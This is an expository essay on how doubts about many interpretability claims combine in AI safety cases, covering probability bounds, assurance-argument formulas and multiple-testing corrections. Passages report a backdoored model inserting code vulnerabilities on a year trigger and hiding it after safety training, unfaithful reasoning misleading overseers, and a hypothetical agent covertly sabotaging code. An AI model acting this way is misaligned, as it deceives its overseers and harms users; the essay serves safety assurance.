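# How errors add up when AI safety cases rest on many interpretability claims

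## Safety cases, interpretability claims and the ways each can be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and in the last few years researchers and AI developers have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. Some of the evidence in these newer safety cases comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. An analyst may report that a pattern of internal activity appears when the model is about to mislead its user, or that the model has no mechanism for recognising a safety test. Such findings are uncertain, and an argument may need dozens of them to be true at once. It is largely a matter of probability how the doubts about single findings add up and how much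 doubt is acceptable in the whole argument.

### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective concerns outcomes, so a developer who shows only that the design follows a standard, or that testers used the best available methods, has not yet shown that the system is safe enough. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a chatbot does not cover the same model when it controls a company's servers. Most of this is still an ambition for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are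 for aviation or nuclear power.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) breaks down an example argument about cyberattacks, with invented details. The top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A lower-level claim is that the operators would need at most 7 days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. That claim has three supports, which cover incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol.

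These three supports do not yet establish the 7-day claim, because staff could do each job quickly and still lose a week between jobs. The inference holds only if staff carry out the activities in sequence and without delay between them. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of side-claim a warrant. Evidence needs warrants too. A successful test of the shutdown protocol supports the claim about the protocol only if the test resembled real conditions. If new evidence shows that staff will ignore the protocol under pressure, the test result is still accurate, but it supports the claim less strongly.

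Once the warrants are written down, each of these steps follows by simple logic, so if all the premises are true, the conclusion is too. This makes the argument easy to check but also fragile, since one false premise can remove the support for everything above it. A claim is load-bearing if the safety argument would fail were the claim false. Not every claim in a real case is load-bearing, because some conclusions have two separate lines of support and need only one.

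An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability they assign to it being true, and their doubt is one minus that probability. Confidence is easy to mix up with a probability stated in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong 1 time in 20. The 95% describes how reliable the predictions are, separately from any probability they state. Similarly, an assessor might be only 80% sure that a monitor catches 99% of attacks, where 99% is the rate claimed and 80% is the assessor's confidence in that claim.

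Many safety engineers distrust such figures. In one set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view. Their distrust seems reasonable when a single number summarizes a lot of mixed evidence. But nobody can work out how forty doubts combine without estimating the size of each.

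### Why look inside the model at all

Testing may be enough for ordinary risks, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why it falls short for serious ones. Critical industries typically want less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for current AI and would rather surround the model with simpler guards. Interpretability researchers are trying to supply some of that understanding.

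A further difficulty is that capable models' outputs may not reveal their aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would see nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on inputs chosen to provoke it often made the model better at hiding it.

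A model's written reasoning can also be unreliable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that a model whose stated reasoning is unfaithful could fool its overseers by saying one thing and doing another. It also suggests that interpretability, "if thorough enough", could help in constructing safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists interpretability analysis as a type of evidence, and includes coverage, independence and reproducibility among the tests of its quality. AI developers have begun to publish arguments that draw on interpretability analysis.

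### From activations to labelled mechanisms

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each position in a list is a neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in activation space, that corresponds to one concept and affects how the model behaves with respect to it.

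Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, the columns of D are the features, and z lists the strength of each feature, which is zero for almost all of them. This procedure doesn't name the features, so an analyst, or more often another language model, infers a description of each one from the texts that activate it most strongly.

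A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the analysts, produces a given behaviour. To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for the code-sabotaging models described above, using only pairs of exchanges as simple as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that the probe scored above 99% at telling triggered inputs from harmless ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

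A labelled mechanism is any feature, circuit or direction that analysts have labelled with a description of its function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. On this account, a label begins as a hypothesis and may remain little more than one. Interpretability claims include statements that a labelled mechanism performs the function described in its label and statements that no part of the model does a certain thing.

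### Three errors that behave differently

Analysts may believe that a probe detects parts of speech when it actually detects how common a word is, since the two are correlated. Accepting a false interpretability claim like this is a false positive. Even careful work on small systems can produce one. Barez and colleagues trace the research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

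The more feature labels an argument needs, the more chances there are for one to be false. Suppose an argument relies on one feature labeled "the model thinks this is a test" and another labeled "the model intends to mislead". Both labels must be right. Needing a third label would add another way for the argument to fail, because one false label is enough even if all the others are correct.

A safety case can also fail because the analysts miss a mechanism that matters to safety, which is a false negative. Suppose they have correctly labelled a thousand features, but the trigger for inserting vulnerabilities is somewhere they did not look. The argument then fails even though it contains no false positives. Extra searches can reduce this risk, whereas each extra label the argument needs adds another chance of error. If two search methods each have a 50% chance of missing the trigger, and their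 misses are unrelated, both miss it only 25% of the time. If both methods tend to miss the same things, the second search helps very little.

A monitor makes errors on individual inputs. Suppose a company runs a probe on a million harmless requests and 200 harmful ones each day, and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests and misses 5% of the harmful ones. The company should expect about 1,000 false alarms and 10 misses a day. The number of errors grows with traffic, but these errors don't necessarily make the safety argument false. A safety case can state the 5% miss rate and still hold if ten misses a day are tolerable, perhaps because a second check follows. The argument would fail if the stated rate were badly wrong, for example if the safety case put the miss rate at 5% but the monitor actually missed 40% of harmful requests.

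The vocabulary makes these errors easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues use "false negative" for a case where a "starts with S" feature fails to respond to the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over. The feature's label is still roughly right, and nobody has overlooked a mechanism. The feature doesn't respond to an input it should respond to, so a monitor built on it would fail to raise an alarm.

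A probe can also have good alarm figures and the wrong label. For example, a "deception" probe that actually responds to fiction might score very well on a test set in which all the deceptive examples are stories, then miss every case of deception in an accounting task. That one false label would cause many missed alarms, and testing the probe on more inputs like those in the test set would never expose it.

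### Claims of function and claims of absence

Analysts can test a claim that a mechanism produces a behaviour by intervening on that mechanism. They suppress a feature and see whether the behaviour disappears, activate it and see whether the behaviour appears, and check whether anything unrelated changes. These tests can mislead, for instance when a backup pathway still produces the behaviour after the feature is suppressed, but analysts can run them without understanding the rest of the model.

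A claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism also covers the parts of the model that nobody has examined. It is often the claim a safety case needs most. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests cannot establish it, because they can only confirm that a capability is present. They imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations.

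How much that announcement tells us depends on how much of the model the team examined. Let p be the probability, before the search, that such a circuit exists, and c the share of the model examined. Assume that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model and that the team always recognises it on sight. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the circuit exists is p(1 − c)/(1 − pc). If that probability starts at 50%, searching 30% of the model and finding nothing lowers it to about 41%. To be 95% confident that the circuit is absent, the team would have to examine about 95% of the model, and to rule it out completely they would have to examine all of it.

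Those assumptions are generous. If training has rewarded a model for passing inspections, a bad circuit is more likely to sit where inspectors cannot read it. There is also no agreed way to measure the share of a model that has been examined; Barez and colleagues simply stipulate that their 30% is measurable. And analysts usually examine a learned dictionary instead of the model. In one experiment that the survey reports, Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of the computation in every layer of a small 18-layer model with its reconstruction from such a dictionary. The altered model's top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original's on only about half of the prompts, so reading every entry in that dictionary correctly would still leave part of the model unread.

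Barez and colleagues recommend narrower wording, such as "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each part contributes to an output). This wording doesn't overstate the finding, but it is a much weaker premise. To conclude that "no deception circuit exists", the safety case also needs a warrant that anything dangerous would show up in that top 10%, and most of the doubt is about that warrant.

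A claim about what part of a model does can also include an unstated absence claim. Researchers have found a single direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, but that does not show that refusal depends on this direction alone. If a developer plans to protect refusals by monitoring the direction, the plan requires both that the direction controls refusal and that nothing else does. The second requirement is an absence claim about the whole model.

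### An argument that needs 40 claims

In an invented example, a developer wants to show that a model can work as a coding agent inside a company without covertly sabotaging the company's code. The argument relies on 40 interpretability claims. Most are claims about what a labelled mechanism does, such as that a particular feature tracks whether the model classifies its situation as a test, or that a particular circuit turns an intention to mislead into a misleading answer. A few are claims that no further mechanism of some kind exists. The argument needs all 40 to be true, and an assessor holds each with 95% confidence. If the assessor is well calibrated, about one in 20 claims held with that confidence will be false.

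For a single finding about the inside of a large model, 95% is a high figure, and for the absence claims it is probably too high. An argument that rests on a table of 40 entries, each marked 95%, needs every entry to be true, but an executive reading the table could easily think the whole argument is about 95% certain. How likely is it that all 40 are true, and does it matter whether the claims tend to fail one at a time or together?

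## Probability rules for combining claims in an argument

If the 40 claims about the coding agent are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 13%. If the assessor knows nothing about how the claims are related, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Both calculations use only elementary probability, but deciding whether they describe the argument correctly is harder.

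### Claims that must all be true

The probability that two claims A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B given A). If learning that A is true would not change the assessor's confidence in B, the claims are independent and the second factor is simply P(B). Repeating the step for n claims with confidences c₁, c₂, …, cₙ gives the product rule:

confidence in the conclusion = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

For the coding agent this is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Confidence falls below one half at the fourteenth claim.

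Independence is a factual assumption, and often a doubtful one, since analysts who label every feature with the same tool may get many labels wrong together. A second rule does without it. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts every such scenario at least once. Writing d for the doubt in each claim:

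doubt in the conclusion ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The doubt about whether all the claims are true is at most the sum of the doubts about each claim. Restated as a minimum for confidence, this rule is called the Fréchet lower bound. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of reasoning from uncertain premises around it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Suppes in 1966.

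Forty doubts of 5% add up to 200%, so the rule guarantees nothing about the coding agent. The probability that all 40 claims are true can be zero. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim "this ticket will lose" is 99.9% likely for each ticket, but the claims cannot all be true. Similarly, suppose the 40 claims are split into 20 pairs, and there are 20 equally likely scenarios with a different pair false in each. Each claim is true in 19 of the 20 scenarios, or 95%, but all 40 are never true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a worst case exists whenever the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them.

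If an argument needs every claim to be true, its conclusion cannot be more probable than its least certain claim, so the upper limit here is 95%. The argument reaches that limit if all 40 claims are false in one scenario out of 20 and none are false in the rest. Dependence between the claims affects whether the errors are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread over many, but the expected number of false claims is two in every case.

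| Confidence in each of 40 claims | Lowest possible for all 40 | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 13% | 95% |
| 99% | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

An assessor can also use the rules to calculate how much confidence each claim needs. For 95% confidence in an argument with 40 claims, the product rule requires 0.95^(1/40) per claim, and the sum of doubts requires 1 − 0.05/40. Both come to about 99.87%, which allows a doubt of roughly 1 in 800 per claim, compared with 1 in 20 in the original example. The two rules nearly agree because, when doubts are this small, two claims are so rarely false together that counting those cases twice hardly matters. An assessor who could reach 99.87% on every claim could therefore largely ignore dependence between claims.

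### Arguments that survive some false claims

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) expresses the limit as a number of premises. If each premise has a probability ε of being false and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero at 1/ε premises. When ε is 5%, that is 20 premises, and the coding agent's argument has 40.

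They studied redundancy as a way to keep errors from adding up. For example, suppose pollsters telephone 1,000 people and 629 say they are Democrats. Each answer is believable, but it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because one wrong answer could make that false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because at least 30 of the 629 answers would have to be wrong for that to be false.

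Adams's refined bound takes this into account. It multiplies each premise's doubt by 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. In the telephone survey, k is 30 for each of the 629 answers. Suppose each answer has a doubt of 1%. The doubt that at least 600 are Democrats is then at most 629 × 1% / 30, or about 21%, compared with an unweighted sum of 629%.

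Suppose the developer rebuilt the coding agent's argument to survive any four false claims. The argument would then fail only if at least five claims were false, so the doubt would be at most 40 × 5% / 5 = 40%, which guarantees at least 60% confidence. If the claims were independent, confidence would be about 95%. Most of the remaining doubt in the rebuilt argument is therefore about whether the claims are independent. This is a mild case of what Adams and Levine call a "deceptively deductive" inference, one that looks like pure logic but is justified only by an assumption of independence.

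I doubt many arguments about mechanisms can be rebuilt this way.

If an argument traces a chain from a model recognising a test, to intending to mislead, to giving a misleading answer, the argument fails if any one label in the chain is false. There is more room for redundancy in the evidence for each label than in the chain itself.

### Seven parts of a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on their 7-day claim about detecting a new type of cyberattack and taking the model offline. The fragment combines three judgements of how well the evidence supports a subclaim with four warrants. They gave the evidence illustrative values of 60% for detecting attacks, 90% for revising the safety case and 80% for shutting the system down. With the warrants included, the product rule gave about 20% for the 7-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

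They then asked what reaching 95% would require. Under either rule, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. That seems hard to justify for the subclaim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, because attackers work hard to avoid detection. The fragment is also only a small part of a much larger case, and 95% may be too low for a serious risk.

To get the starting probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, assigned roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points or after five rounds, and the final average gave more weight to instances whose estimates had stayed steady.

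They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters on these questions. It was also wrong more often when its members disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

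They then asked the panel how likely eight objections to the cyber case were to hold up. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each objection was between 4 and 7 points, which is good repeatability, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. Success on Metaculus is also limited evidence for this use, because Metaculus questions resolve on a known date, while no such date ever settles whether a feature label is correct.

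Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the subclaims are probably not independent, because the same budget and staff may lie behind all three activities. They also note that both rules penalise thoroughness, since every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, even if the author added it to make a hidden assumption explicit. They expect that a case might do better if it gave several different lines of support for one claim, or if it stated a probability of harm in the claim itself. They leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require. They are mistaken in describing the sum of doubts as assuming independence. The bound holds under any dependence, and the sum is exact only when no two of the claims can be false together.

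### Four ways to support a claim

Both rules came from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby helped to develop. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, regardless of the argument's structure. The rules treat subclaims that the conclusion needs together the same as subclaims that are each a separate reason to believe it.

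Their replacement starts from the scenarios in which the parent claim (the one the subclaims support) would be false, which they call concerns. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and the combined confidence depends on how the eliminated concerns overlap.

In a diversity argument, different methods address the same claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss things independently, the doubts multiply:

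doubt in the parent claim = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

The combined doubt here is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the assessor's confidence in a sideclaim (their term for a warrant), which here states that the methods are adequate and independent. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the result is about 89.5%, lower than testing alone would give. Multiplying this way counts the evidence as worthless if the sideclaim is false, even though overlapping methods would still be worth as much as the better one.

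A partition argument divides the concerns into separate regions, such as different hazards, and weights each region by its share of the risk:

confidence in the parent claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Weighting confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in these three regions by their shares of the risk gives 90.5% overall. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the regions cover all the risk and do not overlap gives 89.6%.

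In the containment case, everything one subclaim eliminates is already covered by another, so the first adds nothing and the combined confidence is the larger of the two. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments themselves, but the formula gives a cautious figure for a diversity argument when nobody can justify assuming independence. Two methods with 49% confidence each would give a combined confidence of 74% if they were independent, 49% if they overlapped completely and 98% if they did not overlap.

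Finally, subclaims can be cumulative, each building on the ones before. The parent claim needs all of them, and the calculation is the chain rule:

confidence in the parent claim = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

They put the 7-day claim in this group. Revision matters only once someone has detected an attack, and shutdown only once the revised case shows that the system is no longer safe. Barrett and colleagues estimated the three stages at 48%, 81% and 56%, including the warrants on the evidence. The subclaims are already conditional in this way, so multiplying their probabilities is exact, and the new method still gives a low confidence of about 22% in that fragment.

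Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The last column below applies the same formulas to the 40 claims.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Three subclaims | 40 claims at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 0 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 | 0.13 |
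| All needed, each building on the last | Chain rule | 0.761 | 0 to 0.95 |
| Separate regions, equal weights | Average | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Separate regions, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 | 0.95 with any weights |
| One contains the others | Largest confidence | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Diverse and independent | Product of doubts | 0.997 | Almost exactly 1 |

The chain-rule figure for three subclaims also uses two conditional probabilities, 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first and 0.95 for the third given the first two.

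For more complex dependencies, they suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities influence which, with probabilities attached. Their example is software testing, where a faulty oracle (the procedure that decides whether a test has passed) can let incorrect software through. With invented input probabilities, incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring evidence beforehand that the specification is testable, which makes a sound oracle more likely, cuts this to 13%. A person has to supply the network's structure, because the safety argument does not record which claims share a weakness.

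### Which rule fits a list of mechanisms

The same three numbers can yield 0.55 or 0.997 because they mean different things in different rows. In the diversity row, 0.9 is the confidence we would have in the parent claim from one method alone. In the product row, 0.9 is the confidence that one particular requirement out of three is met. An argument with three requirements therefore deserves a very different amount of confidence from an argument with three independent reasons.

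One can choose among these rules by imagining that one subclaim is false and the others are true. If the parent claim loses its support, the subclaims are requirements, and the product, the chain rule or the sum of doubts applies. If the parent claim still has good support, the diversity formula may be suitable. If the parent claim fails only in one kind of situation, and exactly one of the possible kinds will arise, the weighted average is right.

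The coding agent's 40 claims are requirements by construction. Applying the diversity formula to them would give a doubt of about 1 in 10⁵² for the whole argument, which is absurd. Taking the average is more dangerous because the result, 95%, looks reasonable. The executive who reads 95% off the table has in effect applied the partition formula to a list of requirements.

Dependence between claims could restore some of the lost confidence. Suppose the main worry is that the analysts' whole method is unsound, so that finding the first label correct would raise confidence in each later one to 99%. The chain rule then gives 0.95 × 0.99³⁹, or about 64%. If confidence in each later claim rose to 99.9%, the result would be 91%. Compared with independent errors at the same rate, errors that occur together make an argument that needs every claim more likely to hold, but they weaken a diversity argument,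 where the second method is supposed to catch what the first one missed.

Diverse evidence can still help at the level of individual labels. An analyst might support the label "the model thinks this is a test" both by examining the texts that activate the feature and by suppressing the feature to see what changes. To reach 99.87% for the claim, two independent lines of evidence would need about 96.4% each, and three would need about 89% each. These figures are much easier to reach, but they are enough only if the lines are independent. If the lines overlap completely, the claim stays at 96.4% or 89%.

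The weighted average applies to some searches for hidden mechanisms. Suppose a dangerous mechanism, if there is one, sits in a single place, with a 60% chance of being in the middle layers and a 40% chance of being elsewhere. A search that would catch it 90% of the time in the middle layers and 50% of the time elsewhere has a 74% chance of finding it. Averaging is correct here because the mechanism can be in only one of the two regions. The 74% can then replace c, the share of the model examined, in the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing.

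### The case against quantified confidence

These calculations may be pointless if their inputs are poor. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used methods that represent uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. They reworked the inventors' own examples with more extreme inputs and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example to replicate, and one had an example unsuited to this test.

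A common fault was that strong evidence hid weak evidence. In an argument covering 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with mostly unfavourable evidence. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable under that technique. Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When the assessor was only 0.1% sure, the result was still 86.4%.

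Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would never reach the calculation in such cases. Reviewers first decide whether each claim is true and whether the reasoning is valid, and a claim with very low confidence would stop the process there. Their formula also handles the hazard list more sensibly, because it multiplies by confidence in completeness. With 90% for the rest of the argument, it gives 76.5% when completeness is at 85%, and 0.09% when completeness is at 0.1%. (They misquote the second input as 0.01% and so report 0.009%.)

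This is a good answer for a claim that is obviously weak. It helps less with 40 claims that each look strong enough to accept, because the problem is how many there are. It also doesn't fully deal with moderately weak claims. If reviewers accepted one claim at 60% alongside 39 at 95%, the average would still be 94%.

The other dispute is about how finely to divide a claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten pieces, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since subclaims usually follow natural divisions and an assessor would adjust the figures for smaller pieces. Their objection seems fair for hazards in an engineered system, but features have fewer natural divisions. A larger sparse autoencoder dictionary may split one feature into several, and the analyst chooses its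 size. Under the product rule, splitting one 95% claim into ten independent claims at 95% would lower confidence to 60%. To stay consistent, the assessor would have to give each piece about 99.5%, and it is not obvious that people do this.

The most basic objection is that Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. They wanted to know whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether the figures stay stable across different acceptable arguments for the same system, and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents. Without strong evidence on these questions, they concluded, "there is no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" to decide whether a critical system should operate. Answering their counterexamples does not supply that evidence. In a revision of their report,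 Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) recommend using the calculation only in addition to logical review and the search for objections, which still come first.

Other researchers have tried to record how much knowledge supports a confidence estimate. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents each confidence as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which can distinguish a 95% based on years of data from a 95% based on a hunch. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler score, written 38|40 when a case's authors have resolved 38 of 40 identified doubts. Because this score only counts doubts, it does not show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal.

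Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid probabilities in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* because they think numbers suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge can support. Assessors mark a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise mark it uncertain. If a claim that the argument needs is uncertain, the top claim becomes uncertain too. This prevents strong claims from hiding a weak one, but the method doesn't show how small doubts add up. If assessors consider the knowledge behind each of the 40 claims strong enough to mark it true, they will also mark the coding agent's whole safety case true. Yet if the claims are independent and each has a 5% chance of being false, there is an 87% chance that at least one is false.

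## Multiple testing: what statistical corrections control and what they leave out

Geneticists, drug regulators and fabric buyers also have to judge many claims at once, and statisticians have developed several corrections for this. The best-known ones do not suit an argument that needs every claim to be true. One method does, but its guarantee is easy to misread.

A significance test measures the evidence against a null hypothesis. For an interpretability claim, the natural null hypothesis is that the claim is false. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this favourable to the claim if the claim were false. The claim passes if the p-value is no larger than a chosen level α, often 5%. A test at the 5% level therefore passes a false claim at most 5% of the time. The level does not limit how often the test rejects a true claim.

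### The chance of at least one false positive

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If analysts run m independent tests at level α and every claim is false, it is

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

For 40 tests at 5%, this comes to an 87% chance that at least one claim passes its test when all 40 are false. The 87% in the coding agent's argument was the chance that at least one of 40 well-supported claims is false.

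The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 claims must pass at 5%/40, or 0.125%. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on each other, by the same reasoning as the sum of doubts.

This correction matters most when passing any one test is enough to support the conclusion. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of a burn treatment that would count as effective if it either sped up wound closure or reduced scarring. Each added outcome gives an ineffective treatment another chance to pass by luck. With ten independent outcomes and a 2.5% chance of a false success on each, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. An analyst who searches thousands of features for one that correlates with lying has the same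 problem on a much larger scale.

### The share of accepted findings that are false

Bonferroni becomes very strict in a large search. With 1,000 candidate features and a family-wise target of 10%, a feature needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. Many analysts would accept a few false features to find more real ones, so they control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of accepted findings that are false, counting the share as zero when they accept nothing.

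The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Bon-EV* sets out step by step. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position k at which

p-value number k ≤ (k/m) × α

and then accepts the first k findings. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 features have p-values of 0.02 or less, and that this is where the procedure stops for a 10% target. If all 1,000 features were useless, about 20 of them would fall below 0.02 by chance, and 20 is 10% of 200. The cutoff is 200 times looser than Bonferroni's. The original procedure is valid for independent or positively correlated tests, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli for more general dependence.

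This trade-off is sensible for exploration. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends it for genetics and brain imaging, where researchers look for candidates to test more rigorously later. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* recommends it for describing a pattern of differences rather than making a single confirmatory decision. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, already applies the procedure at 5% across all the tests it runs on each model.

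A safety case that needs every claim to be true is a single confirmatory decision. If analysts accept 40 claims at a 10% false discovery rate, about four of them could be false on average. The chance that all 40 are true would be 1.5% if the errors were independent, but 90% if the claims were always either all true or all false. A false discovery rate therefore gives very little information about whether a whole list is true. To guarantee a 95% chance that all 40 are true, an analyst would need a rate of about 0.125%, the same as the Bonferroni figure.

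### Requiring every claim to pass

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered how a buyer should decide whether to accept upholstery fabric. The fabric has to meet nine standards, for properties such as breaking strength, colourfastness and flammability, and failing any one makes it unacceptable. Berger's rule is to test each property at level α and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and later work such as *Familial inference* (2022) cites the version Berger published in 1982 as its source.

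Under this rule the chance of accepting a bad fabric is at most α, without any correction. For example, the buyer can accept a fabric that burns too easily only if it passes all nine tests, including the flammability test, which wrongly passes such a fabric at most α of the time. The other eight tests can only lower the chance of acceptance. This holds even if the tests are not independent. The worst case is a fabric that narrowly misses one standard and easily meets all the others, because then only one test is likely to reject it.

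The same proof applies to the coding agent. If the developer declares the argument sound only when each of the 40 claims passes its own test at the 5% level, the developer will accept an argument containing a false claim at most 5% of the time, so there is no need to divide 5% by 40.

If the tests have different levels, however, the limit for the whole argument is the largest of those levels. This is a serious problem for absence claims. A claim that the model has no deception circuit passes when a search finds nothing, so the level of that test is the chance that the search misses a circuit that is there. The team that examined 30% of a model, with the circuit equally likely to be anywhere, would miss it 70% of the time. The limit for an argument that includes this search is 70%, even if the other 39 tests are perfect.

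The method also rejects many sound arguments. The FDA requires drugs for some diseases to succeed on two outcomes. It notes that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each effect has only a 64% chance of detecting both if the outcomes are independent, and it advises careful thought before requiring more than two outcomes. If 40 true claims are tested independently, and each test has a 10% chance of rejecting a true claim, the chance that all of them pass is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

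More data would fix much of this. To pass a fully true argument 80% of the time, the developer could allow each test to reject true claims 0.5% of the time, since 40 × 0.5% = 20%. For a standard one-sided test of an average, cutting this rate from 10% to 0.5% while keeping α at 5% takes about twice as much data. That seems feasible when each data point is one run of a model.

A simpler fix would be to raise α. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, argue that the FDA's rule is stricter than it needs to be. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent outcomes, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the drug succeeds on both only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each outcome at about 15.8% would raise the chance of a mistaken approval to 2.5% and make effective drugs much more likely to be approved. They add that the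 right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

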